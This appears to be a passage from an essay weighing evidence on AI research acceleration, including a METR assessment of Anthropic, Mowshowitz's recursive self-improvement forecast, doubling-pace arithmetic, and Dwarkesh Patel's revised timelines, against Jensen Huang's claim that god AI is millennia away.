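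METR sent evaluators into Anthropic with unusual access and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises its main findings. Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to three times. AI's own contribution to research probably accounted for most of the speed-up. The evaluators saw no bottleneck or strongly diminishing returns that would prevent further acceleration.

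Mowshowitz concludes that a simple extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away, which goes further than the evidence supports. The low end of the range, 1.3 times, would be a modest speed-up, and one doubling is not enough to establish a trend. Outsiders also cannot check the reasoning properly, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers. METR also wrote that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

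The arithmetic shows why the argument matters so much for Huang's timescale. Suppose that god AI required 2,000 years of progress at the pace of 2025. If research permanently went twice as fast, the wait would still be 1,000 years. But if the pace doubled every year, starting from the old one, 11 years would be enough:

1 + 2 + 4 + … + 1,024 = 2,047 years of progress

The pace may not keep doubling, and slow experiments would interrupt it long before the eleventh year, when research would have to go 1,024 times as fast as in 2025. The example still shows that a forecast of thousands of years depends on the assumption that the pace stays roughly constant. Huang never argued for that assumption, and METR's assessment suggests that it was already wrong by October for at least one company.

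### "Biblical scales" after 2026

Dwarkesh Patel, for example, shortened his forecast in 2026, and a major reason was how quickly AI had advanced in mathematics. Earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least most of a decade away. On 13 November he wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. This was a week before the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, so earlier results had been enough to persuade him.

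The first part of Patel's new forecast is easier to defend than the second. AI research resembles mathematics in the relevant ways, and *TasteVal* suggests that AI is already good at some of it. The second part covers "every field", including those where experiments take months and nobody agrees on what a good answer is, and the mathematical results are much weaker evidence about those fields. Even if Patel is right about both, matching the best experts would fall short of "supremely well".

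But a delay of this kind is far too short to support Huang's third claim. The mathematics, *TasteVal* and METR's trend all make it harder to believe that research ability will stay at its January 2026 level for thousands of years. The opposing evidence, such as failed judgement tasks and slow experiments, is good reason to add years or decades to the most aggressive forecasts. It is a reason to add millennia only if god AI requires nearly impossible measurements, as it might in some parts of physics. The year's progress does not show whether god AI would arrive in 2035 or 2070, because no one has measured how far current methods can go towards the hardest items on Huang's list.
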